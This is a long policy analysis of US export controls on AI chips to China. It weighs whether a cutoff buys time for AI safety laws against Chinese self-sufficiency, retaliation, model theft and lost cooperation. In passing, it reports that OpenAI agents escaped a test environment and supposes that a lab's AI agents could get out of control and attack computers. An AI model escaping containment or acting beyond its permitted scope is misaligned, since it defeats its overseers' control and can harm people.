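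Amodei said companies should agree on standards among themselves until legislation is in place, because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He added that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since rivals who agree to slow down can look like a cartel.

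The executive branch can move much faster, as it did with the rule on rented chips and the June directive on Anthropic's strongest models. But both actions used export law, which exists to keep goods and technology from foreigners. Washington can impose a cutoff in days but may need years for general safety rules, so the lead could grow for a long time before anyone has a legal way to use it for oversight.

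### What the United States did with its lead

The United States has been ahead of China in AI all along, but for most of that time the federal government did little that looks like oversight. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. He spent much of the year trying to stop the states from regulating AI, and at the end of the year he allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

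US policy began to move toward oversight in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. InfoCom reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its word would be enough to put the public at risk.

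Nothing in this sequence suggests that the length of the US lead determined whether officials acted. By most estimates, the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026, just as officials were becoming more willing to act. They seem to have responded to frightening events. A defender of the plan could fairly reply that there was less to fear in 2025, and that the record of a government that doubted the danger is weak evidence of what one that believes in it would do.

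### What Amodei's five principles need time for

Amodei's five-principle outline of a federal law, published on 30 November, is the clearest account of what the extra months would be for. He thinks America can have "the best of both worlds" by combining such a law with strong export controls, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

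| Principle | What companies would have to do | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally | Writing the assessment, mostly alongside other work |
| Testing and auditing | Let government agencies or licensed outsiders test their models | Setting standards, licensing testers, running the tests |
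| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators the same access as employees | Finding and vetting the evaluators |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | The wait itself |
| Pacing | Stop at set levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match | Safety research, for however long it takes |

The first three principles mostly require institutions, which a government can build while companies keep working. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have given CAISI, the government's testing centre, $300 million over three years. Testing can still delay a release, but that doesn't necessarily reduce the true lead.

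The speed limit does slow research down, though probably by less than 60 to 90 days each time. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the difference. Even if a single new model caused the whole doubling, a company that couldn't use it for 60 to 90 days would work at half speed and lose 30 to 45 days of progress. With two such models a year, it would lose two to three months. A seven-month lead would last more than two years at that rate, even if China didn't slow down at all.

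Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety work. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks even Amodei's longer periods are too short, and says nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating".

Only the fifth principle clearly needs a long lead, and nobody can say how long because nobody knows when safety research will catch up. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators could apply this principle. They argue that scientists can't yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". More time would help only if someone used it to develop better tests. Fist and colleagues argue that the kind of pacing they favour will be impossible unless government officials prepare for it now.

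Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). If so, Congress could pass most of the outline without waiting for a cutoff to work.

Charlie Bullock of the AI law group LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says federal law should be a minimum that states may exceed, and promises to make passing his principles a top priority.

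### What Congress has before it

Several bills pending in early December contain parts of Amodei's outline. The FRONTIER Act, which carries the safety provisions of Obernolte and Trahan's draft, would require frontier developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews. Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

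Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would have auditors check high-risk systems for political bias, a check that has little to do with the risk of losing control of AI (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*).

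The chip bills are closer to passing than the FRONTIER Act. Lawmakers are trying to attach parts of them to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, and the leaders of both parties in the House have said they support adding chip restrictions. One version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The FRONTIER Act has no such bill to be attached to and has lost its bipartisan agreement. If it doesn't pass by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, when the cutoff may already be in force.

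## Whether a cutoff speeds up China's own industry

A years-long cutoff also frees Chinese chipmakers from competing with Nvidia, their main foreign rival. Critics argue that these companies would grow by selling to Nvidia's former customers, until China no longer needed American chips and the American lead had shrunk again.

### How denial could backfire

The objection has four steps:

1. Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia chips buy from Huawei or another Chinese maker, even if the chips are worse.
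2. Those sales pay for research and factories, and the customers' complaints show engineers what to fix.
3. Chinese chips become good enough to compete, first at home and then abroad.
4. The United States has lost its lead, and it has no leverage either, because China no longer needs anything it could withhold.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) concedes that Huawei was investing in AI chips anyway, but predicts that it will invest more if a shortage enlarges its market. The article also notes that Huawei's phones and other devices are common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Future AI systems will probably split their work between data centers and such devices. Once Huawei's data-center chips are nearly as good as American ones, countries where its devices are common will have a reason to buy its chips too. The article therefore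 recommends selling China capable chips, though not the best ones.

Nvidia told Reuters that blocking all American exports had damaged national and economic security and only helped foreign competitors, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*.

The objection is most convincing on software. Thousands of chips can train a model together only if software divides the work well, and Nvidia's software, CUDA, improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding its weak points. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could help improve Huawei's equivalent, CANN, in the same way, because export controls push more of their work onto Huawei chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for those chips and gave Huawei early access that it didn't give Nvidia, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* in Tom's Hardware. Controls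 on machinery can't stop the software from improving, because that work doesn't require foreign machinery.

But this process is at an early stage. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run of an earlier model, R2, on Huawei chips, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that the leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips and then run the finished models on Chinese ones.

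### What China was doing anyway

China's drive for self-reliance began before the American controls. In *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Smith and Burack (2025) count more than $150 billion of Chinese spending on the chip industry since 2014. In 2015 Beijing launched "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan that they describe as a road map for separating from Western technology. In 2020 President Xi Jinping told government and industry to replace foreign technology with Chinese products. Smith and Burack find it hard to believe that he would slow this effort because America sold China more chips.

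They are probably right about the government, but Chinese companies had different priorities. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Companies were buying the best chips available, whatever Beijing preferred. Huawei's share of the Chinese market roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to a fifth. The controls did send customers to Chinese chipmakers, as the objection claims, but this would speed up the industry only if customers and money were what those chipmakers lacked.

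### What limits Chinese production

Chinese chipmakers have more customers than they can serve, as their price increases show. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT, its best AI chip, by 60%. Reuters found that Huawei and three smaller makers had raised prices by 20 to 50%, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. A cutoff that sends them more orders will therefore raise prices before it raises output. Higher prices bring in money for expansion, though, and Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

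The worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half of them will use slower memory that China can make in quantity. Another 430,000 will use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and only 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The foreign stockpile will probably run out this year.

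Only about a fifth of CXMT's current high-bandwidth memory, HBM3, is usable. The company is now starting on the next generation, HBM3E, of which 20 to 30% is usable, compared with about 70% at the Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, one source told Reuters. CXMT has also been late before. It had planned to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but in April it was still ordering only enough materials for samples, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*.

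CXMT has plenty of money to fix these problems, but it can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than eight times as high as a year earlier, and that it raised 66.6 billion yuan (about $10 billion) by selling shares in July. Most of that revenue came from ordinary memory, which is scarce worldwide because of the AI boom, so CXMT would probably have earned much of it even if Nvidia had been free to sell in China.

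Analysts disagree about how much SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, limits their production. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Huawei processors. The Swiss bank UBS expects shortages of advanced manufacturing capacity and memory to limit shipments in both years. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC, so it can deliver less than its wafer capacity suggests. More wafers won't make each chip much better, because without the best lithography machines SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

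Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, shipped 265,000 AI chips in 2025, more than any Chinese maker except Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that T-Head is already testing CXMT's HBM3E memory and could use it in products in 2027. That would help Alibaba train its own models but add little to China's total compute while memory is scarce, because T-Head and Huawei compete for the same supply.

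### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

China looks close to self-sufficient in AI chips in forecasts of market share, but far behind in forecasts of computing power. The market figures below come from UBS and the research firm IDC, as reported in UDN's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成* and World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*.

| Measure | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese makers' share of the Chinese market (IDC, UBS) | 64% (first half) | 83% | 88% |
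| AI chips shipped by Chinese makers (IDC, UBS) | about 1.3 million (first half) | 3.7 million | 5.5 million |
| Huawei's output of computing power as a share of Nvidia's, on generous assumptions (McGuire) | 4% | 2% | no forecast |
| The same, if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (Epoch AI) | about 0.5% | no figure | about 1% |

Chinese makers can take 88% of a market mainly because their competitors have left it. UBS still expects shipments in 2027 and 2028 to fall 20 to 30% short of demand.

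Chinese chips are also less powerful than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the average Huawei chip in 2026 has about 0.6 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100. If the 5.5 million Chinese chips of 2028 were twice as powerful as that, they would equal about 6.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s that year.

Until 2028, memory and machinery will probably limit Chinese output far more than demand will. Forecasts after that are much less certain. Epoch AI calculates that if China's memory makers expanded very quickly, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from about one million in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack two layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which would partly make up for SMIC's old machines. Most of the tools for bonding the layers together are outside the export controls.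 Besi, a leading maker of such tools, got 45% of its sales from China at the end of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of that year.

### Why Beijing turned away the H200

Washington offered China the H200, a better chip than any China could make, and Beijing refused most of the supply. Beijing had done much the same in August 2025, when it told companies to stop buying the weaker H20 just after Washington had allowed sales again, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

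Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips by the end of 2025, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock. But in January 2026, Chinese customs told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country, which one source called "basically a ban for now", according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026).

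Beijing later let in a few H200s. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so by keeping out the chips in Hong Kong, Beijing was giving up compute equal to roughly two-thirds of Huawei's entire output this year, during a severe shortage.

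Supporters of a cutoff infer that American sales can't keep China dependent because Beijing won't allow it. Smith and Burack drew this conclusion from Beijing's refusal of the H20, and noted that it seemed willing to accept better chips that China couldn't yet copy. McGuire thought the refusal was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get a better chip. That explanation fits Trump's approval of the much stronger H200 a few months later, but it doesn't explain as well why Beijing kept refusing once it was offered the H200. China may be holding out for Blackwell, but Reuters' sources did not know whether it wanted leverage or protection for its own chipmakers.

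Critics of a cutoff think American policy taught China to refuse American chips. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute argued in The Washington Times (2026) that Chinese firms had learned from repeated controls that Washington could suddenly cut off their supply, so they thought it risky to build AI systems around American chips. Chinese officials worried that imports would slow their own industry. They considered making companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). If the officials were right, American sales would hold Huawei back.

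Beijing's rationing of the chips looks most like protectionism. Officials reportedly told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, which Chinese chips handle poorly, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors. If the aim is to protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing already guarantees Huawei a home market, and an American ban on the H200 adds little to that guarantee.

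The objection is stronger against the new American restrictions on renting chips. Beijing's import rules didn't shift the overseas rental business to Huawei, but these restrictions might once Huawei has enough chips to sell.

### How a longer lead could become a shorter one

A cutoff quickly reduces China's access to compute, but any boost it gives Chinese chipmaking builds up over years. The cutoff could therefore lengthen the American lead at first and shorten it later.

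Suppose a cutoff removes a share *c* of China's compute on the first day, and Chinese makers respond so well that the country's compute then grows faster each year by a factor of 1 + *g*. After *t* years, China has (1 − *c*)(1 + *g*)^*t* times the compute it would have had without the cutoff. It has made up the loss when

*t* = ln(1 / (1 − *c*)) / ln(1 + *g*)

The table gives the results for cutoffs of one-third and two-thirds. China would lose roughly a third of its compute for frontier training if the remote-access rule worked perfectly, and American chips could supply two-thirds of all Chinese compute by the end of 2027.

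| Extra growth in Chinese compute each year | Years to make up the loss of a third | Years to make up the loss of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 3.3 |

Suppose a cutoff deprives China of a third of its compute, but its compute then grows an extra 20% a year. Using the Institute for Progress' conversion from compute to months, the US lead from compute alone would start at 14.9 months, compared with a constant 13 months without a cutoff. It would fall back to 13 months after a little over two years and to about 10.6 months after five.

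Nobody has measured the extra growth, and it is unlikely to be the same every year. While memory is the bottleneck, extra orders can't speed up production much. If the memory shortage delayed the response by two years, China would need more than four years to make up the loss instead of two. A larger cutoff would also send Chinese makers more customers, so it would probably cause more extra growth than a smaller one. Still, the current shortages suggest that the objection will matter little before 2028 but could matter a lot after 2030.

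The recovery of Chinese industry sets a deadline for a plan to buy time. If America has used up its lead by moving cautiously, it would need to have finished the safety work by then or have another way to stay ahead.

### When decisive AI arrives

Whether a longer lead now is worth a shorter one later depends on when AI becomes powerful enough for the lead to matter most. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes this point by drawing on an essay by two opponents of its view, Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. They asked whether AI would accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time. If it accelerated, they wanted controls on the whole chip supply chain, "to the limits of enforceability".

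Brookings's February 2026 article accepts that a blockade might make sense if a few years' delay would let American companies reach superintelligence first. But if no decisive advance is close, it argues, America gives up the world's largest chip market to steadily improving Chinese chips in return for a lead it doesn't urgently need. The article also judged that progress from larger models had "hit a wall". That now looks wrong, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview followed two months later and the company's progress has sped up since. The argument still holds for anyone who doesn't expect decisive AI until the late 2030s.

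Most people who want to buy time for regulation expect dangerous AI within a few years, so they can consistently accept a disadvantage that comes later. But they could be wrong about the date. Suppose someone thinks decisive AI is equally likely to arrive immediately or in five years. On the figures above, with a third of China's compute lost and 20% extra growth, they would expect a small net loss from the cutoff. With two-thirds lost and the same extra growth, they should favour the cutoff, because the lead after five years would still be almost a month longer than without it.

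### Keeping Chinese companies on American chips

The rival policy, controlled dependence, is to sell China older chips, or rent it newer ones abroad, so that its companies keep using American technology and have less reason to help Huawei improve. American officials seem to have had this in mind when they approved exports of the H200 but withheld Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they hoped to slow China's push for independence without giving up the US lead in performance.

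Renting chips to Chinese companies suits this policy better than selling them, because Washington can still cut off access later. A column in Hindustan Times argues that allowing Chinese companies to rent chips abroad was a deliberate trade-off rather than a loophole. Renting drew Chinese business away from Chinese factories, and it may have let America monitor the data entering and leaving the data centers.

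But controlled dependence gives Chinese developers more compute in the years when buying time depends on their having less. McGuire calculates that three million H200s, delivered in one year, would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Adding them to the Institute for Progress' estimate of China's total compute implies that the American lead would shrink by a little over two months, if the frontier laboratories got their usual share.

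The policy also depends on Beijing, which has already refused most of the chips on offer. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think-tank, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent indefinitely "isn't realistic". He thinks controls buy time, and that what matters is how America uses it.

The leverage Washington gets from China's dependence is also hard to use. Each time Washington threatens to stop supplies, Chinese companies have more reason to buy Huawei's chips. A supplier has to be reliable to keep its customers dependent, and Washington has not been reliable.

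America's controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more for China's independence than whether America sells it chips. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think-tank, considers strict enforcement of these controls the most important way to stop China from building a chip industry that could beat America's. Various institutions estimate that Chinese firms supply only about 20 to 30% of their country's chipmaking equipment. The share is even lower for advanced chips, according to a UBS analyst cited in etnet's *【ＡＩ】分析：中國算力國產化會持續，H200芯片放行不影響趨勢*. If the equipment controls hold, Huawei might be unable to make enough chips to meet China's demand, even without foreign competitors.

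### Lost sales and Huawei's bids abroad

American companies have lost a large market. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion in 2025 because of the restrictions on the H20 alone. Chinese companies ordered two million H200s, which would have brought in about $54 billion at the reported price of $27,000 each if Nvidia could have made them all and both governments had allowed the sales. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also loses sales, though it shipped only 160,000 AI chips to China in 2025.

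Nvidia has grown quickly anyway. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, its revenue in the quarter to late October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about double a year earlier, and it forecast $130 billion for the next quarter without any revenue from data-center chips in China. For now it can sell its scarce chips elsewhere, so it loses much less than the value of the Chinese orders. That would change if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips left over.

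The lost sales are probably not holding back Nvidia's research either. In the same quarter the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, money it could have spent on research. Smaller suppliers may have less spare cash.

Huawei is looking for customers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt. Washington now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, which makes supply from American companies slower and less certain there. But Huawei can't yet meet demand at home. According to McGuire, the 35,000 advanced chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates alone had about half the computing power of all the AI chips that Huawei made in China in 2025. For the next few years, exports might win Huawei long-term customers, but they would leave Chinese developers even shorter of compute.

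## Retaliation, escalation and the loss of cooperation

China can answer a cutoff with restrictions of its own. It may also try harder to steal what it can no longer buy or rent, and it may refuse to join the United States in slowing AI down.

### What China can withhold

China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and other products. NDTV reports that precision-guided missiles and drones contain rare earths. China also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates cited in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium is used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment.

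American data centers depend on China too. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that the AI boom relies on many Chinese components. If Beijing withheld them, American companies would get their computing power later.

Retaliation would have to cause a severe shortage to cancel what a cutoff gains, though. If the rule on rented chips delayed China by six months, China would have about 72% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Retaliation would have to deprive American laboratories of 28% of their compute to restore the old ratio. China is more likely to succeed by hurting other American industries, or the armed forces, until the US withdraws the cutoff.

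Beijing has also given itself new powers over foreign companies. Stan (2026), in *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, describes an American government advisory about them. Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026) lists the decrees, several of which bear on a cutoff:

- Decree 835 lets China penalise companies for complying with American sanctions and export controls, possibly by seizing their assets.
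- Decrees 834 and 839 threaten companies that look for suppliers outside China, including suppliers of critical minerals.
- Decree 841 allows China to stop its citizens from leaving the country if they have broken its rules on exports or technology transfer.
- Decree 842 could force the owners of chip designs to license them.

An American server maker could be unable to obey both Washington and Beijing. If it stops supplying an unlicensed data center in Johor, as BIS requires, Beijing could punish its Chinese business under Decree 835. However, this account of the decrees comes from American officials, and the uses of Decree 835 they cite, in May and August 2026, were against European Union investigations.

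### The rare-earth controls of 2025

China has retaliated against American technology controls at least twice, with different results. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new chip controls. The Biden administration kept the controls and published the AI diffusion rule the next month.

China's second attempt at retaliation worked much better. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Within weeks, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce, and both governments shelved their new measures. The United States also reduced tariffs, and China guaranteed rare earth supplies and suspended its earlier ban on the other minerals.

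China had therefore stopped a new American export control, the rule on subsidiaries, about six weeks after Washington issued it. But the older ban on Nvidia's best chips survived the truce. Trump approved sales of the H200 soon afterwards, though it isn't clear that the truce had anything to do with it. The two countries were also fighting a trade war over tariffs, and Trump might have given up the subsidiaries rule to end it even if China had never mentioned chips.

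Since then, the threat alone seems to have had some effect. In September 2026 NDTV described Washington's main challenge as holding China back without provoking new limits on rare earths. The administration had so far avoided sanctioning Chinese companies for distillation. Supporters of a complete cutoff therefore have to consider that the government may stop well short of one.

Beijing's threat has the same weakness as Washington's, because each time China withholds minerals, it gives other countries more reason to find them elsewhere. The day after the November chip rule came out, Trump was in Manila with the leaders of India, Australia and Japan, promoting deals to reduce their reliance on "any single foreign supplier", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

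### China's response to the November rule

China condemned the rule on rented chips but has done little about it so far. Its Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, the same ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

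One explanation is that Beijing sees Trump as its best protection against harsher controls. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Chinese officials know that divisions within Trump's administration produced the latest restrictions. New limits on rare earths would end the truce and give him less reason to resist the hardliners.

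China may also be waiting to retaliate, so its restraint in November is weak evidence of what it will do in January. Its pause on further rare-earth controls expires with the rest of the truce on 10 January 2027, and the suspension of the minerals ban expires on 27 January. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get licences. Beijing can therefore retaliate, or threaten to, before the rule takes away most of the compute at stake.

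Controls on chipmaking equipment might provoke a stronger reaction. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of such equipment, would probably be "a pretty big red line for China". This is a problem for anyone who wants a long US lead, because equipment controls would also be the best way to stop China from replacing American chips with its own.

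### The cost to Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia

Data-center companies in Southeast Asia bought chips to rent to Chinese customers when that seemed legal. Some Nvidia distributors now refuse to supply anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese businesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The rule itself allows small rentals without a licence, so a small operator could lose its supplier over a legal contract.

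Malaysia has the most to lose because Johor has nearly all of the large sites. In Indonesia, Moonshot has abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data-center capacity. In Singapore, the cloud company Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, and the US has put it and its Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

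Operators may find new customers fairly quickly, since computing power is scarce worldwide. They would be in more trouble if the AI boom ended, because they would still have to pay for the buildings and chips they bought for tenants they can no longer serve.

The rule also puts local companies at a disadvantage, because their American competitors in Johor are largely exempt from its licence requirement. Even a Malaysian university with no connection to China needs a licence to import advanced chips.

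These countries could respond by relying less on American technology. Chatham House argues that Washington's unpredictable policy gives governments reason to be careful about depending on AI systems they don't control. It sees this as a cause of the growth in "sovereign AI" projects, which aim to give a country its own computing power and models. Some governments may turn to Huawei once it has chips to spare.

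Washington needs other countries' help to enforce its restrictions on China. Chan told NDTV that enforcement would mean monitoring data centers in several countries, and Trump had already alienated many of them with his tariffs. A Malaysian official who thinks the restrictions are unfair has little reason to look hard for Chinese companies secretly using data centers there.

### Theft of models and research secrets

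A Chinese developer that can't rent chips or distill American models has more reason to steal model weights and algorithms. ChinaTalk leaves open whether attempts will intensify after the November rule, but argues that the rule makes good security at American laboratories more important.

Stolen weights are more useful than distilled answers. The thief gets the whole model, including the reasoning the company hides from customers, and might get a model the company hasn't released. A single theft could close most of the nine-month gap that ChinaTalk estimates between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones. The gap would then grow again, because the company would keep improving its model and the thief would have only the stolen version.

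A chip shortage makes stealing AI models more tempting but less rewarding. As ChinaTalk points out, running a stolen model for many users takes compute. Training a successor does too.

The cutoff can increase theft only if Chinese spies aren't already doing all they can. They had strong reasons to steal American models before November, and the Google engineer convicted in January 2026 had taken documents long before the new rule. If skill and opportunity limit the spies more than motivation does, the cutoff will have little effect on theft.

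Suppose the US lead over China is nine months and there is a 10% chance that a theft will wipe it out. The average lead is then 8.1 months. If a cutoff adds two months to the lead, the chance of theft would have to rise above 26% before the average fell below 8.1 months. If it adds six, the chance would have to rise above 46%. The probabilities are invented, but they suggest that theft would have to become much more likely before it cancelled the gain.

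Outsiders can't easily judge how well American laboratories protect their models, but what has become public is not reassuring. Besides the Google case, an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, and OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment. None of these cases involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. Anthropic has delayed training its next model partly to improve security, which suggests that it wasn't satisfied with the security it had.

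Model weights are easier to guard than research ideas because the files are so large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Copying it takes three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but two weeks if the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, which gives security staff a fair chance of noticing. An employee can memorize a research idea that saves months of experiments and leave with it.

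### Whether denial makes war over Taiwan more likely

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Some critics fear that chip controls make a Chinese attack more likely. As long as Chinese companies rely on TSMC's chips, a war that destroyed its factories would hurt China as well as America. Without access to those chips, China has less to lose. Its leaders might even see an advantage in destroying factories that supply only their rival, especially if they believed that America was about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

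There is no direct evidence for this motive, and rough numbers suggest it is weak for now. If China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents and the United States has nine times as many, the gap is about 37 million. Huawei is on course to produce about one million in 2028. Even if a war stopped all new supplies to America, China would need decades to catch up at that rate, although American chips would wear out in the meantime. At the 12 to 18 million a year that Epoch AI considers possible for Huawei in 2030, China would need only two or three years.

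Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than AI, and its leaders have to consider their army's chances, the American response and the damage to Chinese trade, so chips alone are unlikely to decide whether China attacks. The lack of an attack in the four years since the first broad controls is weak evidence about their effect, because China hadn't attacked in the decades before them either.

A cutoff might reduce the risk of a war over Taiwan rather than increase it. If AI makes the Chinese military stronger, slowing China's AI progress could make an invasion less likely to succeed and therefore less attractive. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The question matters because a war would be so destructive that a small increase in its probability could outweigh the benefit of a few months' lead in AI.

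### Whether a lasting slowdown needs China

A country that slows down alone has to stop when its lead runs out, unless it is willing to fall behind. A longer slowdown needs China to slow down as well. Suppose that China agrees to develop AI at a fraction *w* of its normal speed while America moves at a fraction *v* of China's normal speed. An American lead of *L* months then lasts

*t* = *L* / (*w* − *v*)

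The table assumes that America moves at half speed and leaves aside what China gains from following American work.

| | Lead at the start (months) | China's speed | How long the lead lasts (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cutoff nor agreement | 7 | 100% | 14 |
| Cutoff that adds six months | 13 | 100% | 26 |
| Agreement, China slows a little | 7 | 90% | 17.5 |
| Agreement, China slows by a quarter | 7 | 75% | 28 |
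| Agreement, both at half speed | 7 | 50% | no limit |

Getting China to slow down by 10% would give America slightly more time than the rule on rented chips, which would stretch 14 months to about 17. A 25% slowdown would give America more time than a cutoff worth six months.

An agreement could also cover dangers that a cutoff only postpones. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its AI agents, the agents could attack computers anywhere, including in the United States. A chip shortage may delay such an accident, but it doesn't make the laboratory more careful.

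The objection to a cutoff is that it makes an agreement on a joint pause harder to reach. China would already have to accept being behind for as long as the pause lasted, and a cutoff would push it further behind before the pause began. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that safety is an excuse, particularly because Amodei, when he called for pacing, also asked democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, hostility lowers safety, which is another reason to worry about how Chinese leaders would see the cutoff.

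Chinese commentary on the pacing proposal has been unenthusiastic. The state-run Global Times said in a headline that the American dispute over slowing down was "not real conflict". Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told NDTV that if the United States wanted cooperation on AI, China would also like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls. He said dialogue on sensitive technical issues first required mutual political trust.

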